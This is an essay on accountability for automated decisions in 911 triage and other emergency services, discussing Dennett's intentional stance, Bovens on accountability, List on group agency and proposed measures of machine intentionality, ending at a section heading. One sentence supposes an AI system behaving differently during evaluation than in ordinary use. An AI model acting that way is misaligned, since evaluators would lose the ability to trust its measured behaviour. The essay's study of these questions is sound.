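# Accountability for automated decisions in emergency response and other critical domains

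## What are the intentional stance and accountability?

The intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Daniel Dennett's theory of this strategy, from the philosophy of mind, offers an account of how people predict what a complex machine will do. Accountability, which is studied in law, ethics and public administration, is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences. Both ideas bear on automated decisions, which are outputs of computer systems that determine, or strongly influence, what happens to a person. Ambulance services, hospitals, armed forces and the agencies that issue public warnings rely on many such decisions, and people can die when one is wrong.

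Suppose a woman calls 911 because her husband feels sick and his jaw aches. A call-taker asks questions and types in the answers. Software compares them with past calls, rates the case as low urgency, and recommends that he see a doctor in the morning, with no ambulance sent. The call-taker passes this on to the woman. Her husband is having a heart attack, and he dies before morning.

Before the call, engineers could have investigated how the software would handle a report of jaw pain by running test cases or studying the program. The man's widow wants to know who must answer for what happened. Either question can be answered without the other. An engineer might have known for months that the software underrated jaw pain, and could have predicted the recommendation exactly, even if nobody had settled who had to explain the death. And a city can accept full responsibility for a system whose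 next output nobody on its staff can predict.

### One chess computer, three stances

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, took a chess-playing computer and considered how an opponent might predict its next move.

An opponent taking the physical stance would predict the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the electrical input through the circuits. Dennett thought this would work in principle but be hopeless in practice, because a computer has too many physical variables for anyone to calculate. People mostly reserve the physical stance for breakdowns, where the relevant fact is easy to find, such as when a computer won't reply because it is unplugged.

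From the design stance, the opponent ignores the state of the circuits and predicts from how the machine is designed to work, following the program's instructions one by one. The opponent can do this at the level of transistors or at the level of the routines that generate and test strategies. At every level, the opponent assumes that each part works as designed, so the prediction fails if a part malfunctions. Dennett argued that a malfunction can be predicted only from the physical stance.

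The best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict in this way. To predict their moves, an opponent has to take the intentional stance, which means working out the best move, given the rules and the goal of checkmate, and expecting the computer to make it. This requires no knowledge of the program, but it assumes that the design is good, as well as that the machine works as designed. If a program handles some endgame badly, the opponent will expect a strong move and the computer will play a weak one.

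For Dennett, the choice among the three stances is practical and does not rank them by truth. One person can switch between them. The intentional stance suits the machine's opponent, the design stance suits someone redesigning it, and the physical stance suits someone repairing it. The stances apply to the 911 software in the same way. A call-taker during a shift treats it as a colleague who knows things, the developer's engineers think about its design, and a technician checks the cables when the screen goes blank.

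Ten years later, Dennett (1981) explained in *True Believers* how to apply the intentional stance. The procedure applies to the call-taker's software as follows.

1. Assume rationality. Treat the software as an agent that chooses sensible means to its ends.
2. Assign the beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to credit a system with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. Here those are the typed answers, the address and perhaps the list of free ambulances.
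3. Assign the desires it ought to have. For this software, the obvious one is that ambulances reach the people who may die without them.
4. Predict that it will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. If the caller reports that someone has stopped breathing, expect a recommendation to send an ambulance at once.

The forecast takes a few seconds and is probably right. But the same four steps also predict an ambulance for the man with the aching jaw, because an agent that knew the symptoms of a heart attack and wanted to save lives would send one. Dennett allowed for such errors by having the user of the strategy start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downwards as circumstances dictate.

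In 1971, Dennett set aside the question of whether software really believes anything, because the predictions come out the same whatever one calls the states behind them. By 1981, he held that any system the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Many philosophers reject that claim, but little in the debate over accountability depends on it. Here, "intentional system" means anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts well, whatever goes on inside. More important for accountability, Dennett also observed in 1971 that people treat chess computers as intentional systems without first settling whether the machines belong to the community of moral agents. Predicting a system's behaviour successfully therefore does not settle whether it can be blamed, and Dennett required more than predictability before holding anything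 morally responsible.

### What "responsible" can mean

The English word "responsible" has several meanings. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated this with a story about a drunken sea captain, which *Hart on Responsibility* retells. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard, which was a duty of his post, but he drank every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which he caused. Hart distinguished four senses: role, causal, liability and capacity responsibility. A slightly different set of four is more useful for automated decisions, as the 911 call shows.

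Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome, which does not require a mind. The software's recommendation contributed to the death, as did the call-taker's decision to follow it, the developer's choice of past calls to train the software on, the manager's decision to buy the product, and the patient's blocked artery. Saying that the software partly caused the death is a statement of fact and does not yet accuse anyone.

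A person is morally responsible for an outcome if it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* gives three conditions that most accounts share. The person must have a causal connection to the outcome and some control over it, know the possible consequences and be able to weigh them, and be free to choose. The call-taker meets the causal condition, but may not have been told about the weakness over jaw pain, and had little freedom if the centre's rules forbid staff to depart from the recommendation. The developer's engineers had more control over the software, but they exercised it years earlier and never heard the call.

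The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. The causes included software errors, inadequate testing, exaggerated claims of reliability and poor follow-up of accident reports. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who analysed the accidents, found it hard to place the blame on a single person. The encyclopedia adds that this does not make those involved innocent, since many of them could have acted differently.

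Accountability is a duty to explain what happened, and a person can have that duty without deserving any blame. A fire chief who started last month may still have to explain to the city council why no ambulance was sent. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty, with or without moral fault. The city might have to pay a victim's widow even if all its employees behaved decently, or it might owe her nothing even if everyone agrees that a manager behaved badly.

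### Accountability as a relation

Politicians and companies use "accountable" as a compliment. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, the Dutch scholar of public administration Mark Bovens calls this use accountability as a virtue. He distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement under which someone can call an actor to account. A software company can claim the virtue in a brochure, but whether the mechanism exists is a fact that an outsider can check.

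The usual definition of accountability as a mechanism comes from Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). It is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify some conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Accountability requires all of these elements. If a fire department chooses for itself when to speak and what about, there is no obligation. If it publishes its software's error rates on a website, that is transparency, which Bovens treats as a precondition of accountability but not a substitute for it, because nobody in particular has to examine the figures. Transparency is still necessary because a forum cannot ask about a system it has never heard of. Seattle's fire department, for example, analysed medical 911 calls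 with AI for more than two years without public disclosure, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

Several kinds of forum could demand an account of the jaw-pain call. Bovens identifies at least five, each with its own standard. Courts apply legal rules, auditors and inspectors apply statutes and prescribed norms, and professional tribunals apply the accepted practice of the profession. Elected representatives, and the voters and journalists behind them, judge more or less as they please. Patients' groups and other stakeholders may also demand an account, though Bovens doubts how often they can impose consequences. These forums can reach different verdicts, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. For example, a court might hold that the call-taker lawfully followed the protocol, while a medical body concludes that the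 protocol itself fell below good practice.

It is harder to say who must answer to the forum, because many people contribute to a decision in a large organisation. The forum can hold the organisation as a whole accountable, which spares it the work of finding out who did what. It can have the head of the organisation answer for everyone. It can hold any one member responsible for the group's conduct, though Bovens considers this hard to reconcile with modern ideas of guilt except in small collegial bodies. Or it can judge each individual by their own contribution, which Bovens thinks is the fairest basis for sanctions. This last approach is also the most laborious, and an automated decision adds people at the developer, whom a city council may not be able to question.

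The account must also address specific conduct. An inquiry can ask the call-taker why they followed the recommendation. It can also ask the people who bought the software why they chose a product that nobody had tested on atypical heart attacks, which is a different decision made on a different date. If the inquiry asks only the call-taker's question, it will learn what happened on one night shift but very little about the system.

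Consequences range from fines, damages and disciplinary measures to resignation or having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can often only expose problems and make recommendations, leaving parliament to apply pressure. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is merely supplying information. Some scholars disagree and consider reporting and debate enough. The stricter view seems right for decisions over life and death, because a developer would have little reason to prepare a good answer if it could lose nothing by giving a bad one.

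### Where emergency services use automated decisions

The 911 call involves triage, the sorting of people by how urgently they need help when help is limited. Computers also contribute to several other emergency decisions. Many of these systems follow fixed rules and are older than today's AI, but their outputs still count as automated decisions.

| Task | What the software produces | What depends on it |
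|---|---|---|
| Call triage | An urgency level, or an alert to a likely condition such as cardiac arrest | Whether an ambulance goes at all |
| Dispatch priority | An order for the waiting calls and a choice of vehicle | How long each caller waits |
| Public warnings | A forecast of where a flood, fire or earthquake will strike, and an alert to phones there | Whether people have time to move |
| Damage mapping | A damage grade for each building, from satellite or aerial images | Which streets rescue teams search first |
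| Hospital triage | A risk score from symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and the like | Who sees a doctor next |

These systems also differ in what happens if the human does nothing. If the software only advises, nothing happens until someone acts. If it decides unless overridden, its choice takes effect, so the nearest ambulance sets off unless a dispatcher cancels it. If it acts alone, no one has the chance to intervene, as with an earthquake alert that must reach phones seconds before the shaking does. The jaw-pain call is hard to classify because the software nominally only advised, but its advice was to send nothing, and a call-taker who does nothing carries out that advice.

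A system can also act alone within narrow limits. New Orleans has had one for about two years, according to TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026). The software takes a 911 call only when every human call-taker is busy and the caller is within about 200 metres of an already reported crash. It then determines whether the caller is reporting the same crash. If so, it gives the caller information or an update; otherwise, it transfers the call to a human. The agency in charge says it has safeguards to ensure callers can reach a person. Even within these limits, the software makes a consequential judgement, because the caller may be reporting a second crash nearby.

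The latest figures on uptake date from December 2026. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on a survey of 740 emergency communications professionals. Actual use is at most 42%, because the figure includes centres that are still comparing products as well as those that run AI on live calls. Respondents wanted AI to start with the routine work of transcribing calls, handling non-emergency calls and translating. They broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

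Practice partly follows these preferences. WKNO's *How AI is lifting the burden on emergency call centers* (2026) described short-staffed centres that have begun to pass non-emergency calls to AI, and Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reported a phased rollout at Westcomm Regional Dispatch, with support for several languages. This use may not be as harmless as it sounds. Someone with an aching jaw may well call the non-emergency line to avoid making a fuss, and the software that answers then has to recognise an emergency. A translation that turns "pressure in the chest" into "discomfort" can make a call seem less urgent before triage begins.

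## Why does treating a computer as an agent suffice for low-stakes tools but not in emergencies?

A call-taker who treats triage software as a knowledgeable colleague is using the same strategy as a chess player who treats a computer opponent as an agent. The strategy works well in chess because the player can predict the computer's next move in the time it takes to study the position, without access to the program. If the prediction is wrong, the player sees this immediately and can plan again, and at worst loses the game.

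Dennett expected treating a system as an agent to work when people have reason to think it is well designed for its goal and cannot practically predict it from its design or its physics. Chess programs meet both conditions. The rules never change, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes that the goal is checkmate, so a player is unlikely to assign the program the wrong beliefs or desires. Every game also tests the program, and programmers can discard versions that lose. Even so, Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and credited program designers with making them come true often enough to be useful.

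The same goes for many office tools. A writer expects a spelling corrector to turn "teh" into "the" because a competent editor would. When it wrongly changes a colleague's surname, the writer undoes the change with a keystroke. The same person relies on the prediction, suffers from the mistake, notices it and corrects it.

Treating a spelling corrector as an agent works whether or not it really believes anything, as with Dennett's chess computer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same strategy to current chatbots, again without requiring real beliefs. So triage software's lack of real beliefs cannot alone explain why the strategy falls short in emergencies. It falls short because it leaves out certain kinds of failure and does not identify who must answer for them.

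### Failures that the assumption of rationality hides

Suppose a 911 centre's software gets the caller's location from the phone network, but uses the billing address when that feed breaks. A call-taker who treats the software as an agent that wants to help will expect it to send the ambulance to the caller. An engineer who knows the design may not foresee the breakdown, but can work out beforehand what the software will do after one and add a warning to the dispatcher's screen.

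Unfamiliar inputs cause a different kind of failure. Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that people can take the intentional stance towards another human in almost any situation, but towards an artificial system only within the domain it was designed for. A human call-taker who had never heard of a certain poison would probably hesitate or ask a supervisor. Software that learned from past calls may rate a poisoning it has no data on as promptly as a sprained ankle, and the screen will look the same. Someone who has examined the training data can find where the software's competence ends, but the call-taker cannot. Strasser and Wilby think the design stance also falls short because it misses the rational patterns that such systems show within their domain, and they propose an intermediate "AI-stance" for machines that work alongside people. An ambulance service that adopted this stance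 would still have to investigate the design to learn where the domain ends.

The software can also work perfectly on familiar calls and still have been trained for a bad objective. Suppose the developer trained it to reproduce experienced call-takers' past urgency ratings. If those call-takers underrated jaw pain, the software will too, and it will still be a success by the developer's own measure. A call-taker who follows Dennett's procedure assigns the software the desires it ought to have, and so assumes that it aims to save lives, when the developer optimised it to agree with old ratings.

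A wrong prediction should alert people to such problems, but Dennett observed that when someone behaves unexpectedly, people first revise what they think the person knew or wanted, and only later question the person's rationality. They suppose, for example, that he didn't hear or doesn't speak English. A call-taker surprised by a low urgency rating may likewise assume that the software found something reassuring in the caller's history. The surprise then increases the call-taker's trust in the software instead of prompting a second look.

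A long run of good results does not remove the danger of treating a computer as an agent in an emergency. Dennett observed that correctly predicting a system's behavior this way cannot confirm any particular account of how the system is designed, because the prediction did not rely on one. Ten thousand sensible recommendations are good evidence about the next ordinary call but weak evidence about a rare call unlike any of them.

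Dennett did not want people to stop at the intentional stance. He compared describing a system as intelligent to taking out a loan, which a theorist must eventually repay by explaining how the design produces the intelligence. Someone playing chess against a computer can do without that explanation indefinitely, but an ambulance service that does without it is relying on a competence that nobody has explained or tested.

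### Why a perfect prediction still names nobody

Even if the call-taker could predict every recommendation the software makes, that would not help the widow of the man with the aching jaw learn who owes her an explanation.

A chess computer cannot take blame, but this does not trouble chess players. In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) counted Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, as an intentional system. He gave it, rather than its programmers, the main credit for the win. Deep Blue could not cheat or do wrong in any other way while playing chess, so nothing it did could deserve blame. Triage software is no more able to take blame than Deep Blue was, but its outputs can contribute to a death.

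The intentional stance can also lead people to blame the wrong party. If the software "decided" that the man could wait, the software may seem to be at fault. *Follow the Norm* (2026) warns that growing anthropomorphism encourages users to treat AI systems as accountable persons, although these systems have no such moral standing. Strasser and Wilby describe the reasoning behind this mistake, in which some commentators assume that whatever acts intentionally is potentially responsible, and that whatever is responsible is a full moral agent. Strasser and Wilby note that Dennett does not argue this way, and they think it makes little sense to blame a computer for breaking down during an important task.

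Popa's *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes an app that monitors its users' mental health and, when the information is ambiguous, overestimates the risk of self-harm and urges the user to get help. An observer could learn to predict this caution from the app's behavior, but explaining it requires mentioning the designers, who chose to overestimate the risk because they wanted to encourage people to seek help. If the app fails a patient, Popa traces responsibility to the designers and programmers, and possibly to the medical professionals who judged the app suitable for that patient.

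Studying the design can therefore help with accountability as well as prediction, provided that the study includes the designers. Borgo, Garbacz and Vermaas (2010) distinguish two versions of the design stance, only one of which requires describing a designing agent. An inquiry into a death needs that version. Someone chose the urgency threshold in a triage program, for example, on a certain date and for some reason.

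Even so, the person who chose the threshold may not be the one who must answer for it. The engineer may have left the company, or the contract may have made the fire department responsible for all settings. Only an arrangement among people, such as a law, a contract or the duties of a job, can determine who must answer. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) observes that much research treats AI systems as things whose behaviour people must track, justify or constrain. It argues that researchers who want to build accountable agents first need to understand more clearly how accountability works in human organisations.

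### When is a design-level check worth its cost?

Nobody can investigate the design of every tool before using it. A simple expected-loss test illustrates how the need to investigate varies. The test is not a published standard, and all its numbers are invented.

Let p be the chance that an intentional prediction is wrong, meaning that the software does something a competent agent would not have done. Let L be the loss from such an error. A design-level check, such as running the software on difficult cases or examining its training data, catches a share r of the errors and costs c per decision. Without the check, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, plus the cost c. The check therefore saves p × r × L, and the intentional stance alone suffices when

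p × r × L < c.

| | Spelling corrector | Ambulance triage |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong prediction, p | 2 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of errors the check catches, r | 50% | 30% |
| Loss per error, L | $0.05 | $5,000,000 |
| Cost of the check per decision, c | $0.10 | $20 |
| Expected saving, p × r × L | $0.0005 | $1,500 |

In this example, the triage software is twenty times as predictable as the spelling corrector, and the check catches a smaller share of its errors. The check is still worth 75 times what it costs. The intentional stance would suffice only if the software surprised people less than once in 75,000 calls.

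An ambulance service that uses only the intentional stance cannot know whether its software is that predictable. To estimate p, someone has to compare the software's recommendations with what happened to the patients, which is already part of a serious check. When an error can kill a patient, not knowing p is itself a reason to investigate.

The test is also only for deciding whether to check the recommendations. If no available check would catch any errors, r is zero and checking wastes money, but that doesn't make the software safe. The service would still have to decide whether to use it at all. If p were zero, the service could skip the check but would still need to settle who answers for the recommendations.

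Another difficulty is that the developer or the fire department pays for the check, while the caller suffers the consequences of an error. A department that counted only its own losses would put a much lower figure on L and might reasonably conclude that checking was too expensive.

### What makes a setting high-stakes?

The size of the loss was decisive in the example above, but size alone is a poor guide. When two grandmasters play for a million dollars, the intentional stance is still the sensible way for each to predict the other. Both chose to play and accepted the risk of losing. Emergencies differ from such a match in several ways besides the amount at stake.

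The damage an error does depends partly on whether anyone can undo it. Suppose a hospital's triage software places a patient too far down the queue. A nurse who walks through the waiting room every twenty minutes may notice that he looks worse and move him up. If the same software makes the same error at a 911 centre and a man is advised to stay at home, the error does more damage because no nurse is there to check on him. L should therefore include only the loss that remains after people have had a chance to correct the mistake.

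They also need time and information to correct it. A patient whose insurer refuses a routine operation may have weeks to appeal. The couple in the jaw-pain call had only until morning, and they did not know that software had rated the call or that there was a decision to contest. When those affected cannot object before the harm occurs, someone has to check the software before it goes into use.

Unlike a chess player who dislikes a program, a 911 caller also cannot switch to another one. The caller gets whatever software the local centre has bought, usually without learning its name, and cannot take the emergency elsewhere. A chess company may fix its product to avoid losing customers, but an ambulance service faces no such pressure from its callers. The call-taker who trusts the software does not suffer from its errors, unlike the writer who uses a spelling corrector.

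Finally, small harms can add up. Suppose new software adds fifteen seconds to each of ten million emergency calls a year. If that delay proved fatal in one call in a million, it would kill ten people a year, and probably none of their families could prove it. An authority that looked only at decisions with obviously grave consequences would miss these deaths, because few people would call a fifteen-second delay a grave harm.

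The writer can reasonably trust the spelling corrector without investigating it, but the developer still ought to test it, because the developer can spread the cost of one set of tests over every use of the product. With the invented figures above, a billion spelling corrections would produce avoidable losses of $500,000, which would justify a $100,000 round of testing.

Whether a tool is low-stakes depends on how it is used. An ordinary spelling corrector installed in a dispatch centre may change "Marsh Lane" to "March Lane" and send an ambulance to the wrong street. The risk of death or other irreversible harm is the clearest reason to demand more than a prediction based on treating the computer as an agent, because no appeal can undo such harm. But a regulator should also ask how many people a tool affects and whether they could object to its decisions or avoid them.

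### Why do people trust surgeons, then?

One objection is that people already trust their lives to agents whose workings they do not understand. A patient expects a surgeon to operate carefully because the surgeon knows anatomy and wants the patient to recover. This prediction is purely intentional, since it is based on the surgeon's knowledge and goals and not on an examination of the surgeon's brain.

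In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) review evidence that human decisions are often opaque too, and worry that people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. The psychologist Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that people do this because they wrongly believe they understand how other humans make decisions, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society.

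Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the argument of Zerilli and colleagues in two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent. Hill rejects this argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* also defends a double standard, arguing that some kinds of situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

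The comparison with surgeons fails even if human minds are as opaque as software, because the patient does not rely on the intentional stance alone. Before the operation, examiners tested the surgeon's knowledge, senior colleagues watched the surgeon operate, and a licensing body granted a licence. If the operation goes badly, the hospital can investigate, the licensing body can take the licence away, and a court can award damages. The patient can rely on a simple prediction because other people have looked for the failures it would miss and it is clear who must answer if something goes wrong.

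These assurances did not require anyone to examine the surgeon's brain, and in this respect Zerilli and colleagues have a point. An ambulance service may not need a complete explanation of how its triage software reaches each rating, but it does need evidence of how the software performs on difficult calls and an organisation that will answer for the results.

A surgeon's exams would not be enough to test software, however. Examiners know from long experience which abilities go together in humans. Someone who can repair a heart valve can almost certainly also tell that the wrong patient is on the table. Software may do well on a hard task and fail at an easy one, so its examiners have to test separately for abilities they would take for granted in a person. A fault in a popular triage program can also harm more people than one surgeon's bad habit, because it can appear on the same day in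 every city that uses the program.

### Can the stance be made rigorous?

Some researchers accept that casual talk about what a machine "wants" is unreliable, but think that precise measurements could make such intentional descriptions useful for accountability.

*Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) offers a mathematical measure of intentional behavior. It describes the world as a set of possible states, in which each action leads to other states with certain probabilities. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. For a chosen outcome, such as a collision, the paper calculates three probabilities from a given state: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the probability under the policy the machine actually follows.

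The scope of agency is the highest chance minus the lowest. It measures how much difference any policy could make. The intention quotient shows where the machine's own policy falls between the two:

intention quotient = (machine's chance − lowest chance) ÷ (highest chance − lowest chance).

A quotient of 1 means the machine does everything possible to bring about the outcome, and 0 means it does everything possible to avoid it. In the following invented example, the outcome is an ambulance arriving too late.

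| | Several ambulances free | Nearly all ambulances out |
|---|---|---|
| Highest achievable chance of late arrival | 90% | 95% |
| Lowest achievable chance | 10% | 90% |
| Chance under the software's policy | 30% | 94% |
| Scope of agency | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Intention quotient | 0.25 | 0.80 |

With nearly all the ambulances out, the software could hardly have changed the result, so the quotient of 0.80 makes it look more at fault than it was. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore give more weight to states with a larger scope of agency. Weighted this way, the two quotients average 0.28, compared with 0.53 unweighted.

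The researchers tested the method on a simulated car that hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk on a slippery road, where a parked truck blocks the view. They drew conclusions only when the scope was at least 0.5. They then treated a quotient of 0.75 or more as evidence of intentional behaviour, and one of 0.25 or less as evidence against it. In the original accident, the quotient was 0.73 but the scope was only 0.18, so they drew no conclusion. They then varied the slipperiness, the pedestrian's caution and whether the truck blocked the view. Across 21 scenarios, the average quotient rose to 0.84 and the scope to 0.50, enough to count as evidence that the car acted to hit the pedestrian.

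The verdict was correct, because Cano Córdoba and his colleagues had programmed the car to hit the pedestrian if an opportunity arose (*Towards Responsible AI*, 2025). They compared it with a cautious driver, which scored 0.14, and a reckless driver that ignored the pedestrian's position, which scored about 0.53. The method reached no verdict on the reckless driver even after 100 scenarios. These results show that intentional language can have a precise, testable meaning, at least in a small simulation with handmade drivers.

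An emergency service would find the method harder to apply. The method needs an accurate model of everything relevant to the incident, and analysts would have to translate a neural network into a policy before they could score it. They would also have to decide which policies count as reasonable comparisons. In the car experiment, the researchers excluded cars that stop when no pedestrian is near. In the ambulance example, suppose that sending the nearest vehicle to every caller immediately would cut the lowest chance of late arrival to zero. Including that policy would raise the first quotient from 0.25 to 0.33, changing the result from evidence against intention to no verdict. Someone would have to justify including or excluding it, because the formula does not determine which comparisons are reasonable.

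The method also cannot detect what a machine takes to be true. Cano Córdoba imagines a self-driving car whose camera confuses the numbers 30 and 80 on speed signs. The car speeds up to 80 km/h wherever the limit is 30, so it scores as if it were speeding intentionally, although the only fault is in its vision. He replies that for other road users the systematic flaw is equivalent to intentional speeding. The danger is the same, but a court would want to know whether the manufacturer had programmed the car to speed or failed to test the camera. Cano Córdoba and colleagues proposed the measure partly to separate intentional harm from negligence, which it fails to do here. They also leave aside how to divide responsibility within a large group, and what to do when a group should answer for an outcome that none of its members intended.

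Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure for AI systems that plan, remember and use tools. By "functional intentionality" they mean a pattern of behaviour and not consciousness. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- purpose, or steady pursuit of an objective
- foresight, or anticipation of consequences
- volition, or starting actions without a prompt
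- temporal commitment, or keeping to a plan over time and through interruptions
- coherence, or consistency between steps and goals

The average of the five scores places the system on one of five levels, from 0 to 4. In the proposal's hypothetical example, software that drafts and revises contracts for a lawyer scores about 3.0, or level 3. It might insert a clause that harms the client without anyone noticing, so Chiappetta and Mahari recommend that the lawyer approve key clauses and that designers limit what the software can change by itself. They want human oversight to increase with the score, and they argue that developers can lower a score, for instance by giving a system less memory.

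The measure is a proposal that still needs validation. Evaluators may disagree about the scores, and a system might behave differently during an evaluation than in ordinary use.

A more basic problem for emergency services is that a system can be dangerous without acting much like an agent. Triage software that rates one call at a time might score 3 for purpose, 1 for foresight, 0 for volition, 0 for temporal commitment and 2 for coherence. Its average of 1.2 would put it at level 1, where Chiappetta and Mahari consider standard monitoring sufficient. Yet one call rated too low could lead to a death. Chiappetta and Mahari allow the thresholds to vary with the setting, so a regulator could demand strict oversight of triage software at level 1. But then the danger to callers would justify the oversight, and the score would add little.

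Chiappetta and Mahari accept that under current law only humans can be liable for what an AI system does. A fire chief who learns that a new dispatch system scores 3.0 has good reason to require human approval of its decisions. The chief and the developer must still agree, before the system handles its first call, which of them will explain what happened if someone dies.

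## Could an automated system answer for its own decisions?

If a dispatch system could answer for a death, the fire chief and the developer would not need to settle which of them must explain it. Corporations are not human, but they already answer for their own conduct in court, so it is reasonable to ask whether a machine could too. The answer depends on what an agent needs to be fairly held responsible, and on whether a machine could bear any consequences.

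### What did Deep Blue lack?

Dennett considered the question using HAL 9000, the computer that controls the spaceship in the 1968 film *2001: A Space Odyssey* and kills four of its crew. Anglo-American law requires a guilty mind for murder. The definition Dennett used covers purpose, belief and negligence but not feelings, so a killer without remorse is no less guilty. Dennett thought that many programs already had simple purposes and beliefs, and he found it hard to say what Deep Blue lacked as a chess player. The legal scholars Ayres and Balkin (2024) assume instead that AI agents lack intentions. They conclude that the law should judge these agents by objective standards such as negligence, so that courts need not decide what a program intended, and should hold the people and companies that use them responsible.

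Dennett argued that Deep Blue fell short of moral responsibility outside chess because it lacked higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs and desires about its own beliefs and desires. A triage program that rates an aching jaw as low urgency has something like a belief about the caller. It would have a higher-order belief if it also represented that its rating rests on very few similar calls, and a higher-order desire if it wanted to become less ready to dismiss such callers. Deep Blue avoided searching the same line of play twice, but its designers had fixed that policy, and it could not examine or criticise how it chose moves. An agent that cannot examine its own priorities cannot reject them, which is a good reason not to blame it for them.

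Dennett also required some knowledge of human life, including a modest understanding of what people go through. He thought hand-coding this knowledge would take programmers hundreds of person-centuries, so he expected a future HAL to learn it through something like a childhood in a humanoid body. He considered the body necessary in practice but not in principle. Language models have since acquired broad knowledge of human life from text, without a body or a childhood, so the knowledge requirement is now much less of an obstacle than he expected.

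An agent that meets both conditions may still have an excuse, and Dennett considered insanity, brainwashing and duress as possible excuses for HAL. He tests for brainwashing by asking whether reasons, such as new evidence, can still move the agent. Suppose the wife of the man with the aching jaw adds that he has turned grey, but the triage program has no field for this. A person who ignored such evidence because of indoctrination might deserve to be excused, but excuses don't apply to the program because it never had the capacity that blame requires.

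In 2019, Dennett held that current AI lacked true agency and called its humanising touches "false advertising", according to Conscious Entities' *Consciousness Not Needed* (2019). In *The Atlantic* in 2023, he called for a ban on "counterfeit people", meaning AI systems that pass for human. Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* quotes his demand that makers be liable for any misuse of their products, and even of their products' products. He also favoured strict liability, under which victims would not have to prove negligence or bad intent, as Schliesser (2023) points out in *Counterfeit digital persons*.

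Schliesser argues that personhood is a moral or legal status, which a machine does not gain merely by being an intentional system. This answers a commenter at Daily Nous who doubted that Dennett, having invented the intentional stance, had any principled ground for objecting to counterfeit people, since treating them as real can be useful. An AI voice that answers a city's non-emergency line is closer to what worried Dennett than a dispatch program, which nobody is likely to mistake for a person.

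### Christian List's argument from corporations

The philosopher Christian List is more open to the idea that machines could be responsible for their decisions. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), he bases his argument on a comparison between AI systems and organised groups such as companies and states. The argument can be set out in six steps.

1. An intentional agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both.
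2. Some organisations meet these conditions. Economists and political scientists cannot explain the behaviour of firms and states without ascribing goals to them, and this is a provisional reason to think that the goals are real.
3. Some AI systems meet the conditions too, with electronics in place of employees.
4. An agent's actions do not automatically belong to the people who made it. Parents do not normally answer for what their adult children do. Everyone who built and ran an AI system may therefore have been careful, and some of the responsibility for a harm may be left over.
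5. The wish to blame something is not enough to make it blameworthy. A hurricane can destroy a town without being responsible for it. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent needs moral agency (it can judge its options as right or wrong and respond to those judgements), knowledge (it has the information it needs to judge them, or reasonable access to it) and control over which option it takes.
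6. Nothing about electronic hardware rules out meeting these conditions.

In the third step, List departs from Dennett's definition of an intentional system. List treats successful prediction only as evidence that a system has the states described in the first step, and that evidence could be misleading.

List illustrates the corporate side with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness at every level of the company, yet nobody bore as much legal responsibility as the disaster seemed to warrant. List would have held the company itself responsible. He thinks a well-organised company can be fit to bear responsibility because it has procedures for judging what is permissible, such as ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge its conduct on moral grounds.

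List concludes from the comparison that regulators should permit autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if the system is fit to be held responsible, its legal representatives take on full responsibility, or both. Whoever is responsible may need financial backing or insurance. If nobody can build a machine that is fit to be held responsible, List suggests making owners or operators strictly liable. He wants to prevent people from escaping the consequences of a risky decision by handing it to an algorithm.

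List acknowledges a weakness in the comparison between AI systems and companies. When a city council tells an ambulance company that its protocol neglects elderly patients, the company can respond because its directors understand the complaint. An AI system has no human members who could understand it. List replies that it matters only whether the system as a whole responds to moral reasons, not how it does so. The company example shows that a responsible agent need not be a single human being, but it leaves open whether a system without human members could be one.

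List describes two ways to build the missing capacity. Programmers can write moral constraints into the software, which makes its compliance easier to check, but nobody has reduced morality to a complete set of rules. They can also train the software on thousands of examples of good decisions, which may capture human judgement better but is harder to verify. Either method could produce a triage program that behaves acceptably without judging anything to be right or wrong. Such a program would be safer but would not yet meet List's condition of moral agency.

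### Is List's rule too strict, or unfair?

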